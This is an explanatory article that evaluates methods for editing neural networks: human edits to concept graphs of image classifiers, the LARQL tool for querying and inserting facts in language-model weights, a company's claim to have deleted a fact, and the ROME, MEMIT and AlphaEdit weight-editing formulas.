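### Accuracy before and after editing

The HNI researchers tried the method on six small datasets. For each, they trained a classifier, found the classes it confused most, such as convertibles and coupes among the cars, and asked people to edit the graphs for those classes. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly before and after the edits.

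| Dataset | Classes edited | Edited classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2 of 12 | 88.33 → 91.64 | 93.06 → 93.61 |
| Cars | 2 of 10 | 83.33 → 91.67 | 86.33 → 88.33 |
| Monkeys | 3 of 10 | 78.75 → 85.00 | 90.00 → 93.61 |
| Flowers | 3 of 10 | 78.94 → 85.76 | 82.37 → 85.57 |
| Fashion | 3 of 6 | 61.71 → 67.14 | 73.79 → 74.37 |
| Buildings | 3 of 17 | 47.78 → 57.78 | 53.73 → 54.51 |

Some of these gains may reflect only a few more correctly classified images. If the car classes are equal in size, the smallest test set that fits all four car percentages has 30 images per class. The rise from 83.33% to 91.67% would then be five more correct classifications out of 60.

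Overall accuracy never fell, but in the fashion dataset, accuracy on the unedited classes probably did. The three edited classes gained 5.43 points, while overall accuracy across all six rose by only 0.58. If the classes are equal in size, the edited classes' gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 2.7 points. The three unedited classes must then have lost about 4 points on average, a locality failure that doesn't show in the overall figure.

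The largest test used GoogleNet, a 2015 classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. People with a background in machine learning edited the graphs for its vehicle classes, and accuracy on vehicles rose from 68.78% to 72.28%. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes went from 69.77% to 69.93%. When 22 students without that background made the edits through a web page, accuracy on vehicles reached 71.13% and overall accuracy stayed at 69.77%. The method therefore doesn't require expertise in machine learning, although the experts' edits raised accuracy more in this one comparison.

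The manuscript reports a gain of about 2 points in a similar test on 13 mammal classes, but the result is hard to use because the table for that test probably contains a copying error. The table repeats the four percentages from the cat dataset, including 93.06% for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas the vehicle test gives 69.77% for the same classifier and classes.

### The edit or the retraining?

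Extra training on labeled images can improve a classifier even without a graph. The researchers also chose classes on which the classifier had done badly, and a class picked for a poor score will often score better the next time by chance. Ruling out these explanations requires running an unedited graph through the same steps, and the HNI manuscript reports no such control.

Its results give some reason to want one. The three edited monkey classes, out of ten, gained 6.25 points. If the classes are equal in size, that accounts for about 1.9 points of the overall rise of 3.61, so the seven unedited classes must also have improved, by about 2.5 points on average. The flower results show the same pattern.

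*The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, a smaller study from Xidian University, tested nearly the same method and included the missing control. The researchers trained VGG-16, an older image classifier, on 30 classes of mostly military objects, with 70 training images and 70 test images per class. It did poorly on three classes of aircraft carrier, and they edited the graphs for those classes. In the graph for the Type 001 carrier, they replaced a patch of background with the ship's island, the tower on its deck. For the Admiral Kuznetsov, they replaced the edge of the deck with the hull number. The table gives the share of test images that each version classified correctly.

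| | Type 001 | Type 002 | Admiral Kuznetsov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| After distilling unedited graphs | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| After distilling edited graphs | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Retraining with the unedited graphs gave no improvement, so neither the labels nor the selection of weak classes explains the gain. Average accuracy on the other 27 classes rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%. This experiment is the most direct evidence that a person's edit to a concept graph can improve a classifier.

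The evidence is also limited. The edited version correctly classified about four to six more images than the control in each class of 70, or about 13 more out of 210 in total. If the two versions had been tested on separate sets of 210 images, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. The probability is likely lower here because both versions classified the same images, but the study reports only one figure per class and no repeated runs.

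Even a solid difference from the unedited graph would not rule out that almost any change to the graph helps. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with a related method from the same university. Their proxy is a list instead of a graph. It scores each image on phrases such as "oval petals" and adds up the weighted scores to choose a class. A program, not a person, finds the phrases that contribute most to wrong answers and sets their weights to zero. Distillation with two teachers then transfers the change to the classifier. As a control, they deleted phrases at random.

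They compared chosen deletions with random ones on three datasets of flowers, birds and aircraft, with two classifiers each. Chosen deletions raised accuracy by an average of 0.72 percentage points and random ones by 0.30. For one classifier on birds, accuracy rose from 74.75% to 75.39% after chosen deletions and to 75.23% after random ones, so random deletions produced three quarters of the gain. On aircraft, the same type of classifier gained 1.06 points from chosen deletions and only 0.09 from random ones. Choosing well does seem to matter, but random deletions achieved about two fifths of the average gain. One possible reason they helped is that distillation used validation images, which were not used in the classifier's original training.

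These figures don't apply directly to HNI, because people's choices may be better or worse than the program's. But they show why comparing an edited classifier only with the original is not enough to attribute the whole improvement to the edit.

### Deleting edges and adding classes

Another HNI test started from a known fault. The researchers trained a classifier on 400 photographs each of toy buses, tanks and other military vehicles. All the buses were in one pose, all the tanks in another and all the other military vehicles in a third. The test set showed all three kinds of vehicle in all three poses.

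On the misclassified images, the graph's nodes mostly counted in favour of the right class, while its edges mostly counted against it. This is consistent with the bias, since turning a toy around changes where its parts appear but not what they are. The users deleted every edge, and the new graph teacher classified the toys by their parts alone. After distillation, the classifier did better on the test set, though the manuscript shows the accuracies only in a chart. The researchers acknowledge that deleting every edge is drastic. It made sense here because they had introduced the bias themselves.

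*A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, the 2021 paper that introduced HNI's proxy, reports an earlier version of this test that checked the diagnosis without editing a graph. Adding 450 photographs of the military vehicles in all three poses raised the classifier's average accuracy from 50% to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose left it at 50%. The weakness found using the graph was therefore real, and more varied training data was another way to reduce it.

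In HNI's most unusual test, the researchers taught a classifier about objects it had never been shown. They generated pictures of eight objects, A to H, made of simple parts such as balls and cylinders, and trained the classifier on them. They then designed graphs for three new objects, I, J and K, using the same parts. To make training examples for I, HNI combined one node from a graph of A, others from graphs of E and G, and the arrangement from a graph of D. The graph teacher learned all eleven classes from these assembled graphs and the real ones.

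Distillation used only pictures of A to H and no correct labels. The student could learn about object I only from the probability that the graph teacher assigned to it on pictures of other objects, presumably those that shared its parts. According to the manuscript, the student could afterwards recognise all three new objects and still recognise the old ones, though the text gives no accuracy figures. The design rules out the alternative explanation that weakens the other tests, because the student had no labeled pictures of I, J or K to learn from. Whatever it learned about them must have come through the graphs.

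The objects were easy for the method because the researchers built the new shapes from parts the classifier already distinguished. If a real class had an unfamiliar part, the graph would have no node for that part.

### Does the graph describe the classifier?

A person who replaces foliage with a radiator grille assumes the graph is right that the classifier used the foliage. The gains in accuracy don't show this, so the graph's faithfulness needs separate tests. Even if the classifier had ignored the foliage, the grille would still be a better clue for the graph teacher, which learns from labels, and distillation could still make the classifier more accurate.

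*A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* describes several. The main one used 119 images that an ImageNet classifier called Xception had got wrong. For each, the researchers used the proxy to find the concept that counted against the right class, and pasted in a better example of that concept from another image. If wheels were the weak point in a picture of a fire engine, they pasted in the wheels of a different fire engine. They then ran Xception itself on the altered pictures:

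- After the swaps that the proxy suggested, 5 of the 119 images were still misclassified.
- After swaps with random patches, 117 were.
- After swaps of concepts that were already good for other good examples, 115 were.

Few explanations of a classifier are checked so clearly against the classifier's own behaviour. The proxy correctly identified patches that were counting against the right answer. But only the successful swaps added evidence for the right class, since the others inserted patches that were irrelevant or no better than the ones they replaced. The test shows that the proxy can tell which patches help and which hurt, but it provides little evidence about whether the classifier combines them in the way the edges suggest.

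The evidence for the edges is weaker. When the researchers moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, the proxy's scores for the edges between the wheels and the other parts fell. This shows that the proxy is sensitive to position, which it receives as input, but not that the classifier depends on the same relations. The result with extra toy-vehicle poses is better evidence that it can. The paper illustrates the agreement between the proxy's predictions and the classifier's with a chart and examples, but doesn't give an overall rate.

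All of these tests concern the graph before an edit. The HNI manuscript reports no check of the round-trip condition afterwards. Someone could check it by running the five steps again on the new weights and seeing whether the person's four concepts now rank highest. HNI represents a concept by average activations in the old classifier, and retraining changes those activations, so a person would have to judge from the patches which old and new concepts match.

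Xiong and colleagues did part of this for individual images. Their classifier had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and one of the phrases their program deleted described a prominent spike in the centre of the flower. After retraining, the score for that phrase on the same image fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The score moved in the intended direction, but they drew their examples from images that the edit had corrected, so it is unknown how often a deleted concept loses influence when the classifier's answer stays wrong.

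## Can a language model's weights be queried and edited as a graph of facts?

In demonstrations, Chris Hay's open-source program *LARQL* lets a user look up facts directly in a language model's weights and write new ones into them with a few typed commands. Its graph is built from the model's actual weights, but the labels on the graph are interpretations that can be wrong, and the graph omits much of what produces an answer.

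### Neurons as keys and values

The idea rests on the per-neuron reading of MLP layers, in which every neuron has a key and a value. These layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of such a layer, leaving out a constant term, as

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the vector at one token position, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i, and f turns negative numbers into zero. The formula is just matrix multiplication written out neuron by neuron, so it holds for every layer of this type. Whether the keys and values mean anything to a person is a separate question, and they tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles.

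The researchers picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. For each neuron, a graduate student then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 passages. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, more of them concerned topics, such as television shows. Between a fifth and a third of the passages fitted no pattern, so even a good label describes only part of what a neuron responds to.

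The values were harder to read. Geva and colleagues turned each value into words by multiplying it by the matrix that the network uses at the end to score every possible next token. They then checked whether the top-scoring token was the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and the match rate rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers. Random guessing would match 0.0004% of the time, so the values do carry information about the next word. But a graph with one edge per neuron, linking its strongest passage to its top-scoring token, would have given the wrong next word for more than 96% of neurons.

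Restricting the graph to the neurons with the most confident top words would help somewhat. Of the 100 most confident neurons, 46 had a top word that matched at least one of their 50 strongest passages. The result in the lower layers may be poor because the decoding step assumes that every layer represents words the way the last one does.

Each layer's output also combines many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every single neuron in it. In those cases, the top word came from the sum of the neurons' outputs, so no individual edge in the graph would have shown it.

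Later work focused more on individual neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same sum, and its title compares the neurons with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express activations through a few active features. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) moved from patterns to facts, introducing a method for finding the neurons that express a given fact. It showed that suppressing or amplifying these neurons changes how strongly the model expresses the fact, and two case studies used such neurons to update or erase facts.

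The researchers called these case studies preliminary. They had tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts, and they left open how the neurons interact and whether a model can use the same stored facts when it reasons. A later critique, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), challenged the inference that neurons store knowledge because they influence an answer.

### The three vectors of a gated neuron

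Many recent models, including Google's Gemma 3, use a gated MLP layer, in which each neuron has three vectors instead of two:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ GELU(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) dᵢ.

The gate vector gᵢ determines when the neuron fires, the down vector dᵢ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and the up vector uᵢ scales the amount added. GELU is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged.

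The up vector can reverse a neuron's effect, because uᵢ · x can be negative. For example, if a neuron's down vector decodes to "Paris" and an input gives gᵢ · x = 2, then GELU(gᵢ · x) is about 1.95. When uᵢ · x is 1.5, the neuron adds 2.93 times its down vector and makes "Paris" more likely, but when uᵢ · x is −1.5, it subtracts the same amount and makes "Paris" less likely. The gate product is 2 in both cases, so a program that uses only the gate and down vectors cannot distinguish them.

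### Looking up "France"

*LARQL* first converts a model into a folder of files called a vindex, short for vector index. One file holds the gate vectors, arranged for fast searching. Another holds the embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. A third lists the words that each down vector decodes to, and smaller files hold names for relations. The 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 has 34 layers and about 348,200 neurons, or 10,240 per layer, and *LARQL* sorts their relations into 512 types.

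To list facts about France, a user types DESCRIBE "France". *Mechanistic interpretability*, a set of personal notes on the program, breaks the lookup into steps that fit the shorter description in the project's own documentation:

1. Look up the embedding of "France".
2. Multiply it by every gate vector in layers 14 to 27 and keep the neurons with the highest scores.
3. For each of these neurons, look up the top word of its down vector.
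4. Attach the name of a relation if the label file has one for that neuron.

The documentation shows this result:

| Relation | Target | Score | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | Paris | 1436.9 | 27 |
| language | French | 35.2 | 24 |
| continent | Europe | 14.4 | 25 |
| borders | Spain | 13.3 | 18 |

Each row is an edge from France to another entity, and each edge belongs to one neuron. The search takes about 33 milliseconds and doesn't need a graphics chip, because the program never runs the model. In an April 2026 video summarised in *LLMs Are Databases* (2026), Hay concluded that language models are physically graph databases.

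### Exact weights, interpreted names

Hay's claim is true of the numbers in the index. The gate vectors, down vectors and embeddings are the model's own, rearranged and perhaps rounded. A user can also run the whole model from the index. The *LARQL* project reports that, for four model families, its predictions for ordinary text and those of standard software now agree to within 0.01% on a measure of prediction quality. The same comparison had earlier revealed three errors in how the program loaded model settings.

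The entity, relation and target names are different, because none of them is written in the weights.

The entity is just the word the user typed. A high score means the neuron's gate vector points in a similar direction to the embedding of "France", and the same neuron may respond to other countries too. The search also sends the embedding straight to layers 14 to 27, whereas in a real prompt every earlier layer has already added something to the vector at "France". The listing therefore shows which neurons would fire on the bare word, which may differ from those that fire when the model reads a prompt.

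The relation comes from outside the model. *LARQL* groups neurons into relation types and marks some labels as confirmed by a "probe", but its main documentation page does not explain how the probe works. The company Divinci AI publishes its own indexes made with the program. Its *Gemma 4 e2b — LarQL Vindex v0.2* lists both clusters of similar gate vectors and a file that matches relations with Wikidata, a public database of facts. A name such as "capital" can therefore describe a cluster well but be wrong for some of its neurons.

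The target is the top word of the down vector, decoded the way Geva and colleagues decoded their values. They found this method most informative in a model's upper layers and nearly uninformative in the lower ones, so restricting the search to layers 14 to 27 of 34 makes sense. But the listing does not depend on the up vectors, which the smallest version of the index leaves out, so the neuron behind "capital → Paris" could be making "Paris" less likely on a given input.

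Readers also can't treat a score as the model's confidence in a fact. In the listing above, Paris scores about 40 times as high as French. The sample in *Mechanistic interpretability* gives the same scores for Europe and Spain but only 9.2 for Paris, the lowest of the four. Perhaps the notes describe an earlier version of the program.

Querying the graph can also give less accurate results than running the model. The documentation warns that graph queries are noisy for GPT-OSS, whose weights are stored in a compressed 4-bit format, and recommends running the model when users need accurate answers.

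### Where "Paris" comes from in a full run

*LARQL* includes a tool that makes it possible to check the graph against the model. Its TRACE command runs a prompt and records how much attention and the MLP layer each add to the score of a chosen word. The documentation shows a trace of "Paris" for the prompt "The capital of France is":

| Layer | Rank of "Paris" | Probability | Added by attention | Added by MLP |
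|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 50 | 0.002 | +22.2 | +34.4 |
| 23 | 10 | 0.024 | −16.9 | +55.9 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.714 | +105.7 | +24.4 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.997 | +4.3 | +94.4 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.999 | +83.1 | +18.7 |

Paris takes first place at layer 24, where attention supplies 105.7 of the 130.1 points added, or 81%. But over the five layers together, attention supplies a little under half, adding 198.4 points while the MLP layers add 227.8. The fact graph leaves out all of this contribution because it has no edges for attention.

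The MLP share also differs from the listed edges because it sums over all 10,240 neurons in each layer, whereas the listing for France has a single edge for the capital, in layer 27. Paris already has a probability of 0.999 by the end of layer 26, so the listed neuron can't explain how Paris reached that probability, though it may help keep Paris ahead through the remaining layers.

The 105.7 points don't prove that attention's weights contain the fact. Earlier MLP layers may have added "Paris" to the vector at the word "France", and the trace would still count it as a contribution of attention once attention moved it to "is". But the neuron in layer 27 can't have been the source of something that attention moved in layer 24. If MLP neurons were the source, they were earlier ones that the listing did not label "capital → Paris".

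This is one trace of one prompt, but it is a reason for caution about editing the most prominent edge to correct a model's answer about the capital of France.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

The INSERT command takes an entity, a relation and a target, and optionally a layer and a strength, called alpha. An example in the *LARQL* documentation inserts (Atlantis, capital-of, Poseidon) at layer 24 with a strength of 0.30. The program then allocates neuron slots and writes vectors for them at several layers, a group that Hay calls a constellation.

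*Mechanistic interpretability* describes the recipe in more detail, though the project's main page does not confirm it. According to the notes, a constellation covers eight consecutive layers around the chosen one. In each layer, the new gate vector combines the embedding of the entity with the average vector of the relation, and the new down vector is the embedding of the target. If the strength α scales the down vector, each inserted neuron adds

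α · GELU(g\* · x) (u\* · x) d\*

to its layer's output, where g\*, u\* and d\* are the gate, up and down vectors in that slot. The notes give no recipe for u\*, which affects both the size and the direction of the result.

A simplified case shows why the strength has to be low. Suppose a, f and r are mutually perpendicular unit vectors for Atlantis, France and the relation "capital". The new gate vector is g\* = a + r.

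- A prompt about the capital of Atlantis gives x = a + r. The gate product is 2 and GELU(2) is about 1.95.
- A prompt about the capital of France gives x = f + r. The gate product is 1 and GELU(1) is about 0.84.

If the up product is 1 in both cases and α is 0.30, the neuron adds 0.59 times the Poseidon vector for Atlantis and 0.25 times the same vector for France. The prompt about France gets 43% of the effect because it shares the relation, and a prompt about the population of Atlantis would get the same share because it shares the entity. Raising α makes the new fact stronger but also increases these unwanted effects, which the notes call "neighbor bleed". Spreading the fact over eight layers lets small additions build up the answer, but they build up for neighbouring prompts too.

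The new neuron also needs a place. An ordinary model file has a fixed number of neurons per layer, and when *LARQL* makes an edit permanent, it overwrites columns of the existing down matrix. Whatever the slot's previous neuron used to add is then lost. The change in a layer's output is therefore the new term minus the old one:

change = α · GELU(g\* · x) (u\* · x) d\* − GELU(g · x) (u · x) d,

where g, u and d belonged to the old neuron. If the old neuron rarely mattered, the second term is close to zero almost everywhere. The main documentation page doesn't explain how the program chooses slots, so it is hard to judge how often an insertion removes something useful.

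### Patches and permanent edits

*LARQL* first stores every edit as a removable patch of about 10 kilobytes per fact. Users can stack several patches or save the difference between two indexes as a new patch. They can also write a short build file that names a base model and the patches to apply to it. Users can therefore inspect the history of edits and undo them, which ordinary fine-tuning does not allow.

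The COMPILE command makes edits permanent and can write to either a new index or an ordinary model file. According to the documentation, compiling to a new index rewrites only the affected columns of the down weights and links every other file unchanged from the original. This account is incomplete, because a neuron needs the new gate vector as well as the new down vector to respond to Atlantis, and the gate vectors are among the unchanged files. If the compiled neuron kept its old gate vector, it would add "Poseidon" whenever the old neuron would have fired. The down weights might compensate for this, but the page does not describe how.

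The round-trip condition has a similar gap. When the program inserts a neuron, it stores the new gate vector together with a record of the neuron's target word. A query for Atlantis can then list Poseidon because the record contains that word, whether or not the weights would decode to it. A stricter check would be to compile the edit into an ordinary model file, build a new index from that file alone, and see whether the same edge appears. The project's main page reports no such check.

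### The Atlantis demonstration

*LARQL* reports a test of the model's answers after an edit. Its demonstration inserts Poseidon as the capital of Atlantis in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, compiles the edit into a new index, and opens that index in a fresh session. For "The capital of Atlantis is", the model gives a probability of 56.91% to "Pose", the first token of "Poseidon". For "The capital of France is", it gives 67.34% to "Paris".

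The first number shows that the edit remained after compilation and produced the intended answer, which demonstrates efficacy on one prompt. Using Atlantis makes the task easier in one respect, because the model presumably had no firmly learned capital for it that the new neurons had to outweigh. Replacing Paris with Lyon as the capital of France would be a harder test.

The second number is harder to interpret. The documentation describes the French fact as preserved, which is correct if that means Paris still ranks first. But elsewhere on the same page, the same prompt gives Paris 97.91%. If both runs used the same settings, the edit cut the odds in favour of Paris from about 47:1 to about 2:1, and adding a second or third fact about capitals might push another word ahead. But the settings may well differ, for example in model version or numerical precision, and the page does not compare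 the two results.

The run with 97.91% also follows an insertion, in which the user has just added the fact that a man named John Coyle lives in Colchester. The simplified case above would predict this pattern, since "lives in" shares neither its entity nor its relation with the French prompt, while "capital of" shares its relation. But the settings are unknown, so this is only a possible explanation. To settle the question, someone could use the program to compile an index with no patches, then run the French prompt on that index and on the edited one, with everything else equal.

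The project also lists a demonstration that inserts ten facts, compiles them and retrieves all ten. The page doesn't include the facts or the prompts, or report how the model's other answers were affected. *Mechanistic interpretability* shows the model answering "Where does John Coyle live?" with "Colchester", which would be some evidence of generalisation. But the notes give the probability as 97.3% in one place and 98.2% in another, and include no record of either run.

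The code comes with hundreds of automated tests, which check that the software does what its developers intended, such as saving a patch correctly. They do not measure how often the model uses an inserted fact when a question is reworded, or how many unrelated answers the insertion changes.

### A company's claim to have deleted Paris

Divinci AI maintains a fork (a modified copy) of *LARQL* that adds tools for editing and removing facts. Its best-known example comes from the company's blog post *Deleting Paris from a Language Model*, which claims that a single small change to layer 27 of Gemma 4 E2B "completely suppresses a learned fact". The company sells AI services and ran the tests itself, and the details give several more reasons for caution.

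The post describes the deletion as

W_new = W − α v vᵀ W,

where the columns of W are the gate vectors of the layer's neurons and v is the gate vector of neuron 11179, scaled to length 1. The formula removes the direction v from every column. For neuron 11179 itself, whose gate vector is some multiple c of v, the result is cv − αcv = (1 − α)cv. With α = 1, this is zero.

The evidence for the deletion is that the neuron appeared in the index with a score of 18.10 before the edit and was missing from the top 25 afterwards. This doesn't show that the model's answer changed, because a neuron with a gate vector of zero scores zero on every query and so drops out of the listing whatever the model answers. The model card for the index, *Gemma 4 e2b — LarQL Vindex v0.2*, uses the same criterion for success. The blog post has a table of prompts before and after the edit, which includes the model's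 words for prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". For "The capital of France is", the "after" column records only that the neuron is missing and doesn't include the model's answer.

Running the edited model would answer the question directly. The post includes a short script for doing this but doesn't show its output. The index service can't be used instead because, according to the model card, the text it generates is incoherent by design, and users who want real answers must export the edited weights to an ordinary model file.

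The label on the deleted neuron raises a second problem. The patch lists its target as 서울, the Korean word for Seoul, rather than Paris. Divinci AI explains in the post that the neuron represents capitals in general, because its top words also include "capital", "capitale" and "Hauptstadt". If so, deleting it should also weaken the model's recall of other countries' capitals. The table has one prompt about another capital, "Seoul is the capital of", which the model still completes with "South Korea". But this tests recall of the country, and the table doesn't include the matching test for the capital, "The capital of South Korea is".

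The label may also be meaningless. Divinci AI writes in its model card that it lacked access to Gemma 4's tokenizer, the program that converts text into numbered tokens, and used the one from Qwen 2.5 instead. Gemma's embedding table has 262,144 rows, while Qwen's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 151,643. Different tokenizers number their words differently, so token 5,000 is usually a different word in each. Divinci AI calls the labels approximate, but a wrong number can produce an unrelated word. If the service also used Qwen's tokenizer to look up "Paris", it would have searched with the embedding of some other token.

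As evidence that the edit is local, Divinci AI reports that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.02% on a sample of 1,024 tokens. A sample that short is unlikely to mention the capital of France, or most other facts that the edit might damage. Divinci AI also claims that a deletion leaves the rest of the model "bit-identical". But by its own formula, the edit changes the gate vector of each of the layer's 12,288 neurons, unless that vector is at right angles to v.

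The two sources also differ on a basic property of the model, the length of its vectors, which is 2,304 in the post and 1,536 in the card. According to the post, a single deletion can't remove a broad topic such as the model's beliefs about religion, and the method failed on Bonsai 8B, a model trained with 1-bit weights. The card mentions perfect scores for deletions in two other model families, but these come from a draft paper, and the post describes that work as unpublished.

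As of October 2026, nobody outside the two projects seems to have published a test of edits made with the original program or the fork. A compiled edit is an ordinary model file, so anyone could test the edited model on the kind of test set that Meng and colleagues used.

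## How do methods that edit weights directly compare?

Researchers have tested direct weight editing, which uses no graph, far more thoroughly than any graph-based method for editing language models. The best-known method, ROME, computes a small change to one weight matrix, and its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend the same formula to thousands of facts. On the standard tests, these methods replace a single fact almost every time. They do much worse when the edited model must write its own answer, when edits accumulate, or when other facts should change as a result.

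### The ROME update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one W_down matrix as a linear associative memory, like the one with two capitals, but its formula accounts for overlapping keys.

Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already uses, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best possible fit, with the smallest total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a W satisfies

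WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The edited matrix Ŵ must turn a new key k_new into a new value v_new exactly, and otherwise keep ‖ŴK − V‖² as small as possible. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual tool for minimising under a constraint, gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk_newᵀ,

where Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. Subtract the first equation from this one, write C for KKᵀ, and the update follows:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k_new)ᵀ.

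The requirement Ŵk_new = v_new then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v_new − Wk_new) / ((C⁻¹k_new)ᵀk_new).

The numerator is the gap between the value we want and the one the layer now returns. C is the key covariance, which records how heavily the existing keys use each direction. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from the directions those keys use most. The change is "rank-one", meaning it is a column times a row, so two lists of numbers describe it completely even though it can alter every entry of the matrix. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained network, so Meng and colleagues estimate C by running the model on a sample of Wikipedia text.

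Suppose France's key is (1, 0) and Italy's is (0.6, 0.8). If we ignored C and used France's key alone, as in the earlier example, Italy's answer would shift by 60% of the difference between Lyon and Paris. With these keys, C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so C⁻¹k_new is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with France's key is 1, so France's answer gets the whole change. Its dot product with Italy's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so Italy's answer is still Rome.

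Adding a third key, (0, 1), for Spain changes C⁻¹k_new to (0.82, −0.24). France's answer still changes by the full amount, but Italy's shifts by 37% of that amount, and Spain's shifts by 29% in the opposite direction. The simpler edit would not have changed Spain's answer. ROME minimises the sum of the squared disturbances, and once there are more keys than dimensions, that minimum is usually above zero.

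### Where the key and the value come from

ROME computes its key at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer chosen by causal tracing (a way of locating facts). The key is the average input to W_down at that token over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. It therefore identifies France, but not the question about its capital.

Only the value depends on the relation. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model predict "Lyon" when the vector replaces the layer's output at "France". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "France is a", so that the model still treats France as a country. The weights change only in the final step, when the formula stores the pair.

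Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements to insert into a model, such as one that places a landmark in another city. For each statement, they checked whether the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, they checked whether the old answer had the higher probability. The table gives the percentage of successes for GPT-2 XL, with each edit applied to a fresh copy of the model.

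| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME is the only method that does well in all three columns. Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as the fine-tuned model's, but found it somewhat less fluent.

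The method in the knowledge-neuron row adds a scaled word embedding to the output weights of the neurons it selects, which resembles part of what the graph editor *LARQL* does. The knowledge-neuron method barely changed the model's answers. *LARQL* also writes new gate vectors, so it might do better, but this result gives no reason to expect single-neuron edits to work.

### Thousands of facts at once

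Repeating ROME soon fails. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, its scores were already falling at 32 edits, according to Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, handles a whole batch together. It no longer requires the new pairs to hold exactly, and minimises the error on old and new pairs combined:

‖ŴK₀ − M₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − M₁‖².

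K₀ and M₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and M₁ the new ones. If Δ is the change to W, the best fit satisfies

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ.

The original weights already satisfy WK₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting that leaves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = M₁ − WK₁ is the gap for each new fact and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. In practice, C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much the old facts count. A typical value of λ is 15,000.

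*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same two goals, preserving old pairs and memorising new ones, but only ROME requires the new pairs to hold exactly. If the memory contained only France and Italy, and C₀ were equal to C, MEMIT would move France's answer halfway from Paris to Lyon, because the old and new pairs have the same key and equal weight.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which keeps the change to any one of them small. On GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the model should have at the subject's last token after layer 8. The update to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, the update to layer 4 a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until the update to layer 8, which is meant to close the rest. The program recomputes the activations after every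 update, so later updates can make up part of any shortfall.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited statements, 88.6% on rewordings and 73.7% on similar subjects, compared with 83.5% on similar subjects for the unedited model. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, the scores were 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. ROME, applied to GPT-J 10,000 times in a row, scored between 50.2% and 50.4% on all three. Choosing at random between the old and new answers would score about the same, so the model had probably lost most of its ability to tell them apart.

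### Changes that bypass the old keys

MEMIT trades old facts against new ones. AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to avoid the trade by allowing only changes that have no effect on the keys it protects:

1. Collect the keys for 100,000 fact triples from Wikipedia as the columns of K₀.
2. Find the directions that these keys hardly use. They are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues, which measure use, are 0.01 or less.
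3. Put those directions into the columns of a matrix Û and compute P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps only the part that lies along them.
4. Multiply every change by P before adding it to the weights.

If the keys do not use those directions at all, PK₀ = 0, and therefore

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer then returns exactly what it did before for every protected key. The full update is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

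K₁ and R mean the same as in MEMIT, K_p holds the keys of previously edited facts, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes.

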